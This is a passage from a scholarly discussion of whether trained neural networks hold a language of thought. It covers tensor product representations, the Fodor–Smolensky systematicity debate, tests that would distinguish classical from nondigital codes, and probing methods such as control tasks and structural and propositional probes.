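The first condition fails if the verb is added back with the role vector (0.6, −0.8), because this equals 1.2 times the subject vector minus the object vector. A subject reader would have to give 0 for both the object and the verb, but the only pair of numbers that does so is (0, 0), which also gives 0 for the subject. Three roles therefore need role vectors with at least three numbers. When a network has too few, its readings gradually become contaminated. Smolensky calls this graceful saturation, whereas a row of registers loses any item beyond its capacity. McCoy and colleagues add that unbinding can still be quite accurate when the roles are not independent.

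The second condition fails when a network stores two sentences by adding their grids. Adding "cats chase dogs" to "birds watch fish" makes cats and birds both subjects and dogs and fish both objects, so the total is the same as for "cats chase fish" and "birds watch dogs". This matters for a language of thought because Piccinini's minimum standard requires whole sentences to combine into larger ones.

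Smolensky's remedy is to build complex roles from simpler ones. A word can fill the role "subject of the first clause", whose vector is the tensor product of a vector for "subject" and one for "first clause". Repeating this allows clauses inside clauses, but each level multiplies the size of the grid. If fillers have 100 numbers and basic roles have 10, a single clause needs 1,000 numbers, a clause within a clause needs 10,000, and the next level needs 100,000. A network whose activation vectors have a few thousand numbers cannot hold the full grid for a deeply nested sentence, so it would have to compress the grid or keep only part of the structure.

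### From the grid to an activation vector

McCoy and colleagues use a more general form of the TPR, which allows for compression:

W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

The part in brackets is the sum of the grids. The matrix W turns this sum into a vector of whatever size the network uses, and the vector b shifts the result. W and b are the same for every sentence.

Multiplying by W and adding b can make a simple code hard to recognize. Suppose that A, B and C have the values 1, 2 and 3, so that the pair CA is the vector (3, 1). If we replace each vector (x, y) with (x − y + 5, 2x + y), CA becomes (7, 7), BA becomes (6, 5), CC becomes (5, 9) and BC becomes (4, 7). The letters are hard to guess from these numbers, but changing the first letter from C to B always subtracts (1, 2), whatever the second letter is. A network can recover the original vectors with one matrix and a shift. If W maps a large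 grid to a much smaller vector, though, it may map different grids to the same vector, and then no reader can tell them apart.

Other vector codes for structured content are special cases of this formula. Gayler calls them vector symbolic architectures and traces them all back to Smolensky's tensor products. A well-known example, Tony Plate's holographic reduced representation, binds two vectors into one of the same length. It does this with circular convolution, which adds up certain entries of the tensor product grid. For vectors of two numbers, it adds the top left entry to the bottom right one, and the top right entry to the bottom left one. "Cats chase dogs" then shrinks from four numbers to (1.8, 0.6), and "dogs chase cats" to (0.6, 1.8).

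The smaller code introduces noise. Reading the subject of "cats chase dogs" from the shorter vector returns (1.8, 0.6), which is closer to cats than to dogs but matches neither exactly. Fernandez and colleagues explain that such a code needs a clean-up process to remove the noise, for instance one that compares the reading with a stored list of words and picks the nearest. This kind of clean-up sorts every reading into one of finitely many types, which is part of what Piccinini means by a digit. A network that used it after each step would therefore be closer to a digital code.

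The formula covers the whole family of codes, so finding that it fits a network's activations doesn't show which code the network uses. McCoy and colleagues accept this and say that they care only about what the codes share, which is binding by multiplication and combination by addition. They also note that networks usually have no operation that computes a tensor product. The formula describes the vectors a network ends up with but not how the network builds them. McCoy and colleagues argue from experiments that trained networks, including large language models, approximate such vectors.

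In a transformer, some of a sentence's order is also kept across vectors, since each word piece has its own vector at every layer. Binding still matters because attention brings information about other words into each vector. The vector at the end of "cats chase dogs" may have to represent both nouns and which of them did the chasing.

### Are the parts really there?

Smolensky developed the TPR partly in reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 critique of neural networks. Their main example was a network with one unit for each concept. Such a network has the binding problem, because turning on the units for "John", "loves" and "the girl" doesn't specify who loves whom. Fodor and Pylyshyn added that the problem would remain if each concept were a pattern over many units.

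Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, argues that if this step were sound, no network could represent structured meanings. But a network can be built to run a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a digital computer, and Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that such a network can represent structure. Chalmers thinks they overlooked that a pattern, unlike a single dedicated unit, can change with the concept's position. In the toy code, cats as subject adds the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) to the grid, and cats as object adds (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 0).

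Fodor and McLaughlin (1991) raised the more serious challenge in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity: Why Smolensky's Solution Doesn't Work*, first published in 1990. The TPR does not meet their requirement that a constituent be present whenever the whole is. For example, the grid for "cats chase dogs", written out column by column, is (1, 0.6, 0, 0.8), which contains neither (1, 0) nor (0, 1).

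Aydede, in *Language of Thought*, reconstructs what he takes to be their real worry:

1. Thinking is systematic because mental processes respond to the constituents of thoughts.
2. A process can respond only to something that is actually there.
3. The constituents of a TPR are not there when the vector is.
4. So no process can respond to them, and they can't explain why thinking is systematic.

Fodor and McLaughlin accepted that TPRs have constituents "in an extended sense", but they accused Smolensky of confusing having a structure with representing one. For example, the number 17 in a catalogue of sentences might stand for "cats chase dogs", which has a subject, without having a subject itself.

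The philosopher Tim van Gelder answered in 1990 by distinguishing two kinds of compositionality. In concatenative compositionality, the whole contains its parts side by side, as a written sentence contains its words. Functional compositionality requires only reliable general procedures for building the whole from its parts and recovering them. The serial number has neither kind, because only the catalogue connects 17 with cats. The TPR has the functional kind, because the same procedure extracts the subject from every sentence.

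Arithmetic offers another example of the functional kind. Let cats be 1, dogs 2 and chase 3, and use these numbers, in word order, as the powers of 2, 3 and 5. "Cats chase dogs" is then 2¹ × 3³ × 5² = 1,350, and "dogs chase cats" is 2² × 3³ × 5¹ = 540. Anyone can recover the words by factorising 1,350, although the number does not contain them as separate pieces. The code is also digital, so being digital is a separate matter from having parts that lie side by side. Fodor and McLaughlin's objection concerns only whether the parts lie side by side.

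The premise that processes cannot respond to a TPR's constituents looks weak. If the object's role vector is changed to (0, 1), the column-by-column vector for "cats chase dogs" becomes (1, 0, 0, 1). This is the vector for cats followed by the vector for dogs, so both words are present in the sense that Fodor and McLaughlin demanded. One fixed matrix converts this code into the blended one for every pair of words, and its inverse converts it back. Smolensky points out that if a network only computes weighted sums, it behaves exactly the same way with either code, apart from the effects of damage and what it can easily learn. Nonlinear units break this equivalence, but the nonlinear parts of most networks begin by multiplying their input by a matrix, and changing that matrix can compensate for the change of code. It is therefore hard to believe that the words have effects in one code but not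 in the other.

### Operating on the whole vector

A defender of Fodor and McLaughlin could say that reading a word out of the vector makes the word present, so the network is an ordinary symbolic system that stores its symbols in an unusual way. This reply works only if the network has to read the words out before it can use them.

A rule can swap the subject and object of a sentence without extracting either filler. Replacing each row (x, y) of the grid for "cats chase dogs" with (0.6x + 0.8y, 0.8x − 0.6y) changes the first row from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8) and the second from (0.6, 0.8) to (1, 0). The result is the grid for "dogs chase cats". The same rule works for any two fillers.

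Chalmers showed by experiment that networks can learn operations of this sort. He used a type of network invented by Jordan Pollack, which compresses three patterns of 13 numbers into a single pattern of 13 and learns to unpack it. The network applied this step repeatedly to encode 125 active sentences, such as "John loves Michael", and their 125 passives, such as "Michael is loved by John". Chalmers then trained a second network on 75 of the pairs to turn the code for an active sentence directly into the code for its passive. He tested it on the other 50 active sentences, and all 50 outputs unpacked into the correct passive. The reverse transformation also worked every time.

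The test sentences were new only to the second network, because the first had learned to encode all 250. Each slot had only five fillers, and training covered 60 per cent of the possible sentences. Chalmers says that people need far less exposure than that, and he offers the experiment as proof that such a network can exist. The small scale doesn't matter for that purpose, because a network that had only memorised 75 pairs could not have got the other 50 right.

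He also concludes that the second network never extracts the words. The result doesn't quite establish this, because the network's middle layer of 13 units might have separated the words, at least partly, before recombining them. The matrix that exchanges subject and object is better evidence that extraction is unnecessary, because we can inspect every step of its calculation.

### Why systematicity might still need explaining

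Fodor and McLaughlin had a second objection, which none of this answers. A referee asked them whether Smolensky could simply build mechanisms that respond to the constituents without making them explicit. Chalmers reports that they said this missed the point and repeated Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint that a designer could just as easily wire the network differently, so the design would not explain why it is a law that minds are systematic.

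Chalmers answers that networks with the wrong wiring are just the wrong models. A human brain with different wiring might not be systematic either, and nobody counts that against the law. The relevant question is whether a mind that grew up in different circumstances would still be systematic. A full explanation therefore needs a property that makes networks systematic and an account of why development reliably produces it. In 1993, Chalmers thought that researchers had found the property but lacked the account of development.

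This seems the right way to divide the problem, but although the tensor product representation (TPR) explains how a network could be systematic, it leaves open why training should lead to a TPR when a lookup table would also work. For artificial networks, researchers can at least investigate this directly by training many networks on different tasks and examining what they learn.

The two sides never settled the matter. Lars Niklasson and van Gelder's *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) observed that no major classicist had conceded the point in print. Fodor's *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (1997) declared that Smolensky's solution still did not work. McLaughlin's *Classical constituents in Smolensky's ICS architecture* (1997) offered what he called a partial reply to a 67-page answer from Smolensky.

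Aydede thinks both sides misunderstood what was at stake. Fodor and Pylyshyn defined their position by two conditions: representations have structure and get their meaning from their parts, and processes respond to that structure. Neither condition requires the parts to lie side by side. Defenders of the language of thought had always described it as a theory about cognition and left the physical details to others, so they could hardly make a physical detail essential to it. Aydede concludes that if a TPR network meets both conditions, it has a language of thought of a new and interesting kind. He leaves open whether any network meets them.

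Aydede would count such a network as a version of the classical view, while Piccinini would call it nonclassical because its code isn't digital. They differ mostly over the word "classical". Both agree that a vector can have constituents without containing them as separate pieces, which is the point that matters for reading activations.

### Structure without symbolic computation

TPR networks fail Chalmers's test for Fodor's version of the hypothesis because their mental words are not the smallest units of computation. In the toy code, "cats" is a pattern of two numbers, and the network multiplies and adds the numbers one at a time. Even the side-by-side vector (1, 0, 0, 1) fails, since the network still computes on numbers below the level of words. Chalmers similarly argues that a language model may hold a sentence as a row of separate word vectors, and so have discrete constituents, but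 still do all its computing on individual units that mean nothing by themselves.

This gives Chalmers an answer to the objection that such networks merely implement a language of thought. In the usual sense, one algorithm implements another if it is a more detailed version with the same inputs and outputs. A network that only bound, unbound and exchanged words might meet that definition, but binding and unbinding are a tiny part of what a network can do to a vector. It can also respond to the whole vector at once, for instance to how similar one sentence is to many others, and Chalmers suspects that operations of this kind explain most of what neural networks are good at. He takes the success of deep learning as strong evidence that no symbolic algorithm produces, or could reproduce, their behaviour.

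That evidence concerns performance in general, so a network might still run something close to a symbolic procedure for one task, such as adding numbers, and rely on similarity for another. The distinction still matters in practice, because someone who recovers "subject: cats" from a vector has learned about one aspect of it, and the network's next step may depend on others.

### Three positions on symbols

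McCoy and colleagues describe three views of how neural networks relate to symbol systems. On the eliminative view, the success of networks shows that theories of thinking don't need symbols, which describe what networks do only roughly and often misleadingly. On the implementational view, which Fodor and Pylyshyn held, a network can behave like a symbol system only by implementing one internally. On the limitivist view, which comes from Smolensky, networks approach symbol systems in the limit but in practice realise them only approximately.

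Suppose that a later layer in the toy code reads the subject of "cats chase dogs" slightly wrongly and gets (1, 0.1), which is cats with a trace of dogs. In an exact implementation, the layer would treat this as cats alone. According to limitivism, the trace of dogs can affect what the network does next, though usually not by much, and the network's behaviour approaches that of a system with real symbols as the reading error shrinks towards zero. An eliminativist would say that "subject: cats" is only a convenient summary of the two numbers and may fail badly for other sentences.

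McCoy and colleagues favour limitivism, mainly because their symbolic formulas usually match networks closely but not perfectly. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a formula would also fit imperfectly if the network implemented a symbol system exactly but the researchers had guessed some of its roles wrongly. They also decline to say which limit they mean, which could be unlimited training, unlimited size, perfect numerical precision or the absence of noise. These are different claims, since a network could become more symbolic with more training but not with greater size.

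Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, also expect the truth to lie between elimination and implementation. But they argue that symbolic systems describe the problems minds have to solve, while neural networks increasingly explain how minds solve them. McCoy, an author of both papers, goes further in the later one and puts symbols in the network's internal processing. If symbols describe only the problem, a network could solve it without having any constituents to find in its activations.

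The differences between a network and an exact symbol system might be noise, or they might be useful. McCoy and colleagues lean towards thinking they are useful, because much of language is a matter of degree and strict rules handle it badly. On that view, rounding (1, 0.1) to "cats" would discard information the network uses.

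## What the nondigital hypothesis predicts a probe will find

Piccinini describes representations that mirror some of the structure of natural language at a coarse grain, sort things into categories, and encode information nondigitally. The computations that process them respond to syntax and to "many other features". If a trained network has such representations, five predictions follow. Piccinini himself makes no predictions about reading activations, and he states that a detailed model of a Nonclassical LOT is beyond the scope of his paper. The five predictions extrapolate from a theory about brains, and he might not accept all of them.

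The predictions are only useful if rival hypotheses predict something else. One rival is classical LOT, which has to be a claim about activation vectors, since every network on an ordinary chip is digital at the level of bits. On this hypothesis, training has sorted the vectors into finitely many types, and later layers respond only to a vector's type. The other rival is that the network has no LOT. It might predict text well from statistics about which words occur together, without any state that works as a subject or a predicate.

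| Test | Nonclassical LOT | Classical LOT | No LOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode who did what to whom | Works, with accuracy falling gradually as sentences get more complex | Works exactly, up to a fixed capacity | Works only where word order or common knowledge gives the answer |
| Look for the units that hold the subject | Other constituents share them | The subject has its own | No stable answer |
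| Use the probe in new contexts | Accuracy falls, but part of the code stays the same | Accuracy holds | Accuracy falls, and no common code remains |
| Replace the activation with the nearest ideal symbolic vector | Most behaviour survives and some changes | Nothing changes | Behaviour breaks down |
| Edit only the syntax | Behaviour moves part of the way | Behaviour moves all the way | No selective effect |

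### Structure, location and context

The prediction about decoding follows from Piccinini's claim that the representations mirror some linguistic structure. The errors should be graded because a nondigital code has no sharp capacity limit. Each extra clause should make the probe's reading slightly less accurate, and the probe should confuse "cats" with "kittens" more often than with "tables". But a badly fitted probe would make similar errors on a digital code, so graded errors alone are weak evidence of a nondigital code.

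Sentences like "cats are chased by mice" can help show that a network has some LOT. A probe that relied on the first noun, or on what cats usually do, would wrongly identify cats as the chasers. Even a correct answer may only reflect the structure of the text the network has just read. *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?* (2023) similarly points out that discrete constituents in people's sentences do not show that their thoughts have them.

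The prediction about location is the weakest of the five. If a network's code is spread out as Piccinini thinks the brain's is, no group of units will hold the subject alone. But multiplying by a fixed matrix can turn such a code into one that gives each word its own place, so whether a researcher finds separate places depends on whether they look at single units or at combinations of them. A graded code can also have separate places. In the vector (0.7, 0.3, 0, 1), the first two numbers could represent a subject that is a blend of cats and dogs, and the last two an object that is purely dogs. Finding separate places would therefore not refute Nonclassical LOT.

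If the network's processing uses many features besides syntax, the code for "cats" may also carry information about the topic and so differ between a passage about pets and one about hunting. A classical symbol has to stay the same across contexts. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum require the same TALL in the thoughts that John is tall and that Mary is tall. They contrast this with a system in which GREEN changes identity depending on whether it combines with APPLE or PEN.

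A classicist can still allow a word to change its meaning. "Bottle" means the contents in "Mary drank the bottle" and the container in "Mary smashed the bottle". In *The Language of Thought Hypothesis as a Working Hypothesis in Cognitive Science*, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum discuss the option of giving each meaning its own mental symbol. The code would then jump between a few fixed values, whereas Nonclassical LOT predicts that it changes gradually.

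A probe's accuracy can fall in a new context even when the constituent is still there. Suppose that in sentences about pets, the code for cats is (1, 0) and the code for dogs is (0, 1), and that a probe outputs "cats" whenever the first number is larger. In sentences about hunting, the network adds 1.2 to the second number of every noun. Cats become (1, 1.2) and dogs become (0, 2.2), so the probe classifies both as dogs and its accuracy drops to chance. The difference between the two codes is still (1, −1), and subtracting 1.2 from the second number makes the probe work again. A researcher who sees accuracy fall should therefore train a second probe in the new context and compare it with the first. If the two probes have nothing in common, the case for a reusable constituent is much weaker.

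### How a classifier makes a graded code look digital

Suppose the subject read from an activation vector is (0.55, 0.45), a blend of 0.55 cats and 0.45 dogs. A probe that has to choose between the labels "cats" and "dogs" outputs "cats", as it would for (1, 0), so the single symbol comes from the probe's output format.

The probe's confidence does not reliably reveal the blend either. A common kind of classifier computes the probability of "cats" as

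p = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(x − y)))

where x and y are the two numbers and k is the size of the probe's weights. For the blend, x − y is 0.1. The probability is 0.62 if k is 5, 0.88 if k is 20 and 0.99 if k is 50. Training on clean examples of cats and dogs favours a large k, because it pushes the probability of each correct label closer to 1. The same blend can therefore look like a toss-up or a near certainty, depending on how long the researcher trained the probe.

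Statistics over many sentences can be even more misleading. One network might hold the 0.55 to 0.45 blend in each of 100 sentences, while another holds pure cats in 55 of them and pure dogs in 45. The classifier labels all 100 blends "cats" but splits the pure symbols 55 to 45, so the labels make the graded code look more clear-cut. Averaging the vectors doesn't help, because the average is (0.55, 0.45) in both networks. The difference shows up only in the individual vectors, before classification.

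A probe that predicts amounts instead of labels has the opposite fault, because it might return 0.93 and 0.97 for two occurrences of "cats" even if every later layer processes them identically.

### The nearest-symbol test

A better test is to round the network's own activations and see whether anything changes. It needs a symbolic formula, such as a TPR, that gives an ideal vector for every sentence. For an activation vector h, the researcher then does the following:

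1. Find the ideal vector s that is closest to h.
2. Calculate the remainder, e = h − s.
3. Put s in place of h and let the rest of the network run.
4. Compare the new output with the original one.

The most similar existing test comes from McCoy and colleagues, who replace activations with vectors computed from a fitted symbolic formula and check the network's behaviour.

For the blended subject (0.55, 0.45), the distance to cats is 0.64 and the distance to dogs is 0.78, so rounding gives (1, 0). If the next layer sets the probability of the word "barked" equal to the second number, rounding lowers that probability from 0.45 to 0, so the remainder carried information that the network used. In another network, the next layer might predict "barked" only if the second number is larger than the first. The probability is then 0 before and after rounding, and the layer treats the vector as a digit.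 The two networks have the same activations, so no probe could tell them apart. Whether a code is digital therefore depends partly on what later layers do with it.

A blend like this could arise before the text makes clear which animal is the subject. Some models of human sentence processing keep several candidate structures partly active until one is selected. A network that worked this way would be graded in its early layers and close to digital in its later ones, so the researcher should repeat the test at several layers.

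A change in behaviour after rounding has two less interesting explanations. One is that any unfamiliar vector may disrupt the network. To check this, the researcher can keep s and add the remainder from another sentence with the same symbolic structure. If the remainder carries information about topic, for example, the output should shift towards the other sentence's topic instead of just getting worse.

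The other explanation is that the formula omits something. If it has no role for tense, for example, the remainder will contain the tense, and rounding will change the behaviour of even a perfectly classical network. Adding back half of the remainder can help distinguish the two explanations. In the graded toy network, this gives (0.775, 0.225) and a probability of 0.225 for "barked", halfway between the two earlier values. If the remainder held a missing digital symbol, the output should stay the same over a range and then jump as more of the remainder is added back.

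The result will still be a matter of degree. Piccinini expects brains to exaggerate differences near the boundary between categories, so a nondigital network, like a digital one, may respond only weakly to variation within a category. Digital circuits respond slightly to such variation, but they shrink it at each stage until it no longer affects the output. The researcher has to decide in advance how large an effect on the output would show that the network uses variation within a category.

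### Editing the syntax alone

The last prediction concerns edits that exchange the subject and object of "cats chase dogs" inside the network and leave everything else alone. The researcher compares the result with what the network does when it actually reads "dogs chase cats". A simple measure is

share = (edited − original) / (target − original)

Suppose we ask the network who is chasing. It gives "dogs" a probability of 0.05 after the original sentence, 0.95 after the reversed sentence and 0.68 after the edit. Reversing the sentence raises the probability by 0.90 and the edit raises it by 0.63, so the edit accounts for 70 per cent of the difference.

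In a Classical system, processing responds only to the symbols and their arrangement, so a complete edit should account for 100 per cent. Nonclassical LOT predicts a shortfall. For example, the vector may also encode how surprising the event is, which the edit would leave unchanged. Chalmers also has reason to expect a shortfall, since he thinks most of what networks do with their vectors is not symbolic. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues could accept one, because they allow other computations alongside those that use a language of thought.

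A shortfall can also mean the edit was incomplete. A transformer may hold copies of the same grammatical information at several positions, and the researcher may have changed only one. The evidence for Nonclassical LOT would be stronger if also editing a named nonsyntactic feature, such as the topic or how surprising the event is, removed the shortfall.

### What would count against the hypothesis

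If rounding never changed what a network did, constituents kept the same codes in every context, and syntactic edits had their full effect, the network would have a Classical LOT in its activations. That would refute the nondigital hypothesis for that network, though not for brains. If the apparent constituents could not be reused in new contexts, and editing them did not change who did what to whom in the network's answers, that would count against both a Classical and a nondigital LOT.

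Nonclassical LOT predicts an intermediate result on nearly every test. Piccinini's terms "some", "coarse" and "many" are too vague to determine how much accuracy a probe should lose or how much behaviour should survive rounding, so almost any mixed result would fit. Researchers can seriously test the hypothesis only if they specify beforehand which features the remainder carries and which behaviour will change when they remove it.

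High accuracy from one linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of activations, does not distinguish between the hypotheses, because a weighted sum can read both digital and graded codes. The network also may not use the information the probe extracts. The activations are continuous numbers under all three hypotheses, so their continuity does not favor any of them.

### What should count as finding a language

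Even a successful edit leaves open whether the structure amounts to a language. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum explain their six marks as follows:

- Discrete constituents: in "That is a pink square object", one can delete "square" and leave the rest intact. In a picture of a pink square, the same patch represents both the colour and the shape.
- Role-filler independence: the role of lover is the same in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", and John is the same in both roles.
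- Predicate-argument structure: a predicate applies to an argument to make something true or false, as in "John smokes". The representation itself must have this structure, so a single unit that stands for the whole thought does not qualify.
- Logical operators: there are separate symbols for NOT, AND, OR and IF.
- Inferential promiscuity: the system can use the representations in inference automatically and without natural language.
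- Abstract content: a symbol can stand for bottles in general, without any particular shape or colour.

They predict that the six marks tend to occur together, though they do not insist that every language of thought has all six. They support this mainly with psychological experiments. For instance, people can forget a book's colour but remember whether it was open, or remember the colour and forget whether it was open, which suggests that memory holds the two features as separate constituents.

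Attah and Machery (2023), in *Is evidence of language-like properties evidence of a language-of-thought architecture?*, object that other formats could explain evidence of language-like properties. They complain that even mistakenly swapping two objects' colours counts as a sign of role-filler independence. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues reply that the swaps they rely on happen in memory, after the mind has bound colours to objects, so the colours must still be separable. A similar experiment on a network would damage a vector after binding and check whether it loses one feature at a time.

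Quilty-Dunn and colleagues also rule out tensor products, because they hold that constituents must stay discrete when combined. On this view, a network could match McCoy and colleagues' formula perfectly and still have no language of thought. That seems too strict, because subtracting cats ⊗ subject from the grid for "cats chase dogs" leaves exactly dogs ⊗ object, so the TPR passes the deletion test that Quilty-Dunn and colleagues apply to "pink square".

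Piccinini thinks the marks are too weak, even all six together. He argues that neural activity can form discrete clusters without being language-like, and that any system flexible enough to apply one operation to different inputs can keep roles independent of fillers. Any format can be used in inference, and ordinary neural networks represent abstract categories. He finds the other two marks, predicate-argument structure and logical operators, ambiguous. On their weakest readings, object tracking and the two-cup task would satisfy them without any sentences.

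These objections are good against much of the evidence but weaker against the definitions. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum require predicates and arguments in the representation itself, and operators that are constituents. If the operators join predicate-argument structures, the system has both atomic and complex sentences, which is all that Piccinini's minimum requires. But the definitions also let operators attach to maps. A mind could then have the thought that cats chase dogs in one system and the negation of a map in another, and show all six marks without forming a complex sentence. So Piccinini is right that the six marks are not enough, but they need only the further requirement that the operators apply to the sentences.

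That suggests two things to test in a network. One is whether the code for "cats chase dogs" recurs inside the codes for "cats do not chase dogs" and "cats chase dogs and dogs bark". The other is whether the network has different codes for "That spherical object is red" and "That red object is spherical", a pair of sentences from Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum. Both sentences attach the same two properties to the same object, but the predicate is different in each, so a sentence-like code would distinguish them, while a code that only attached properties to objects would not.

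*Properties of LoTs* (McGrath, Russin, Pavlick and colleagues, 2023) asks whether the six marks are symptoms of a language of thought or constitute one. If they are symptoms, some underlying mechanism makes them occur together, much as shared genes explain why members of a species have similar features. A network could then show all six marks and still lack a language of thought, because something else produced them. If the marks constitute a language of thought, such a network has one, whatever produced them.

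McGrath and colleagues add that some of the marks overlap by definition, so finding them together is less impressive than it looks. Predicate-argument structure, for example, presupposes discrete constituents and role-filler independence. In their reply, Quilty-Dunn and colleagues admit they are unsure which view is right. Their working hypothesis is that the marks are symptoms of an underlying mechanism, but they cannot yet say what it is.

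The constitutive view is easier to apply to artificial networks. Researchers can test whether predicates apply to subjects and whether operators apply to the results, but they can't look for a mechanism that nobody has described. Piccinini's minimum also fits this view, since it specifies what the representations must do and leaves open what produces them. However, the marks explain less on this view, because showing that a network's code has the structure of a language would not explain why training produced that structure.

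## Decoding studies: probes that read out syntax, propositions and text

Much of the evidence that trained networks hold structured content comes from probes. Some probes output grammatical trees, some output statements in logical notation, and the newest output answers in English. A probe that can produce more structure can also add more that wasn't in the network, so each kind needs a check on how much of the structure came from the network.

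### How researchers design a probing study

The toy probe for cats and dogs followed the typical design that Jin and Rinard (2024) describe in *Latent Causal Probing*. In an example from Davies and Khakzar's *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), the probe gets the vectors for "The cat meows for dinner" one at a time and should label them determiner, noun, verb, preposition, noun. The researchers train the probe on part of the data and report its accuracy on the rest.

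A probe can label "cat" a noun in a new sentence simply because "cat" was a noun in its training sentences, so it matters which examples a study holds out from training. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, set a harder test for networks that process images. They used 18 classes of images, each combining one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two outlines. A probe for the horizontal layout, for example, was trained on some classes and then tested on whether it could find that layout in the others. The networks passed, which suggests that they encode a layout in much the same way whatever shape and outline go with it. But Lovering and Pavlick point out that their tests apply to the network and the probe together, so two systems with identical internal vectors could get different results. They also leave open whether the concepts cause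 the networks' behaviour.

A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) uses texts about objects in seven boxes, each of which holds up to three objects. There are 100 possible objects, and a separate probe for each predicts whether it is "present" or "not present" in a given box. Probes that always predict "not present" are right for at least 97 of the 100. Counting only the objects that the text mentions is a stricter measure, but the paper warns that it can still overstate the probes' performance. If all seven boxes are full, the text mentions 21 objects and 18 of them are absent from any one box, so probes that always predict "not present" still score 86 per cent.

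### Control tasks and the power of the probe

A probe may also do well because the probe itself has learned the task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tries to address this problem. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check called a control task. The researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so "cat" might always be 7 and "meows" always 3. The labels have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe can learn them only by memorising each word's label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

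Suppose a large probe scores 97 per cent on parts of speech and 92 per cent on a control task with random labels, while a small probe scores 95 and 70. The large probe is more accurate, but its selectivity, the gap between the two scores, is only 5 points, against 25 for the small probe. The small probe's result is therefore better evidence about the network, though a control task doesn't show whether the network uses the property. Researchers often add a second comparison, with a network whose weights are random.

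Control tasks favour simple probes, but not everyone accepts that preference. Davies and Khakzar describe both sides of the debate. Supporters of linear probes argue that a classification network must make its classes linearly separable by its last layer, and that a linear probe has little capacity to memorise. Supporters of more powerful probes reply that networks are nonlinear and do not need to keep information linearly separable in earlier layers. They argue that a probe should resemble the network it reads, because it then better reflects the information the network can use.

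Whether a probe should be powerful or weak depends on the question. If the question is only whether a vector contains some information, a powerful probe is fine, because it can't reliably recover information that isn't there. For syntax, that test is too easy to pass, because a vector that merely recorded the words in order would contain everything needed to work out the grammar, and a powerful probe could do the parsing itself. Testing whether the network has already parsed the sentence therefore requires a probe too weak to parse it.

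The choice of probe can also change conclusions about how a network processes language. Davies and Khakzar recount an influential argument, based on the accuracy of probes at successive layers, that the language model BERT processes a sentence in the traditional order of surface features, then syntax, then meaning. *Probing via Prompting* tested another model, GPT-2, on five linguistic tasks, using a method that leaves the probe much less able to learn. The properties were still present in GPT-2, but perhaps not in that order. Both results may be right, since they concern different models.

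### Syntax trees from distances

Grammarians draw "cats chase dogs" as a tree in which a link joins the verb to each noun. The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, which is 1 from "cats" to "chase", 1 from "chase" to "dogs" and 2 from "cats" to "dogs". In 2019, Hewitt and Christopher Manning asked whether language models arrange their word vectors in a way that reflects these distances. Their structural probe is a matrix B, which training adjusts until, for every pair of words i and j in a sentence,

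|B(hᵢ − hⱼ)|² ≈ the number of links between i and j

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the activation vectors for the two words. Suppose B turns the vector for "cats" into (1, 0), the one for "chase" into (0, 0) and the one for "dogs" into (0, 1). The squared distances are then 1, 1 and 2, as they should be. To get a tree, the researcher links the closest words first, skips any link that would close a loop, and stops when every word has a connection.

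Hewitt and Manning trained the probe on sentences that linguists had annotated. On new sentences, it recovered most of the links from BERT and an earlier model, ELMo, but far fewer from word vectors that ignored context.

The procedure returns a tree for any set of vectors, even random ones, so its output is evidence only if it matches the correct tree better than a simple guess does. Linking each word to its neighbour, for example, requires no knowledge of grammar, yet it gives the right tree for "cats chase dogs" and gets many links right in longer English sentences. Hewitt and Manning's probe did much better than that. It applies one fixed matrix to every sentence, so it can do little parsing itself, and the layout it finds probably comes from the network.

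But the layout doesn't show who does what to whom, which a language of thought needs to represent. In "dogs chase cats", each noun is one link from the verb and two links from the other noun, so we can't tell from the distances who is chasing. The polar probe, which Pablo Diego-Simón and colleagues introduced in 2024, also reads the direction from one word's vector to another's. Subjects and objects can then lie in different directions from their verbs. These directions are a candidate for how a network represents the difference between subject and object, although it might track grammar only to predict the next word, without representing what the sentence says.

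### Propositional probes

Other probes decode what a text says. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, used stories about beakers of coloured liquid and trained a probe to identify what each beaker held. The researchers fixed in advance which activations the probe read and which answers it could give. It read the activations at the words that had introduced the beaker and picked one entry from a list of all possible contents, on the assumption that only one could be true.

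Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built statements out of parts instead. Each of their texts gave two people's names, countries, occupations and favourite foods. From the activations for "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru", for example, the probe should produce LivesIn(Alice, Laos) and LivesIn(Bob, Peru). It works in three steps:

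1. Four word probes scan the activations for names, countries, occupations and foods. Each possible value, such as Laos, has its own direction, which comes from averaging activations that represent it. If no direction fits well enough, the probe reports nothing at that position.
2. A binding score measures how strongly the activation for each country, occupation or food belongs with the activation for each name.
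3. The procedure assigns each country, occupation or food to the name with the highest score and writes down the statement.

In the second step, Feng and colleagues assumed that the activation for "Alice" is the sum of a part that represents the word and a part that marks what it belongs with. They erased the marking part in a text about two people, so that the model could only guess which country went with whom. Then they looked for small changes to the activations for a name and a country that, made together, would restore the right answer. They computed the binding score from the 50 most effective directions out of 5,120. This method selects directions by their effect on the model's answers, whereas an ordinary probe finds whatever correlates with a label.

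The model was Tulu-2-13B, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. All the training texts came from simple templates. For the test, another language model rewrote texts of this kind as short stories and translated the stories into Spanish. One measure is the share of texts for which the probe listed all six correct statements and no others. The other is overlap, the number of statements that appear on both the probe's list and the correct list, divided by the number of distinct statements on the two lists combined.

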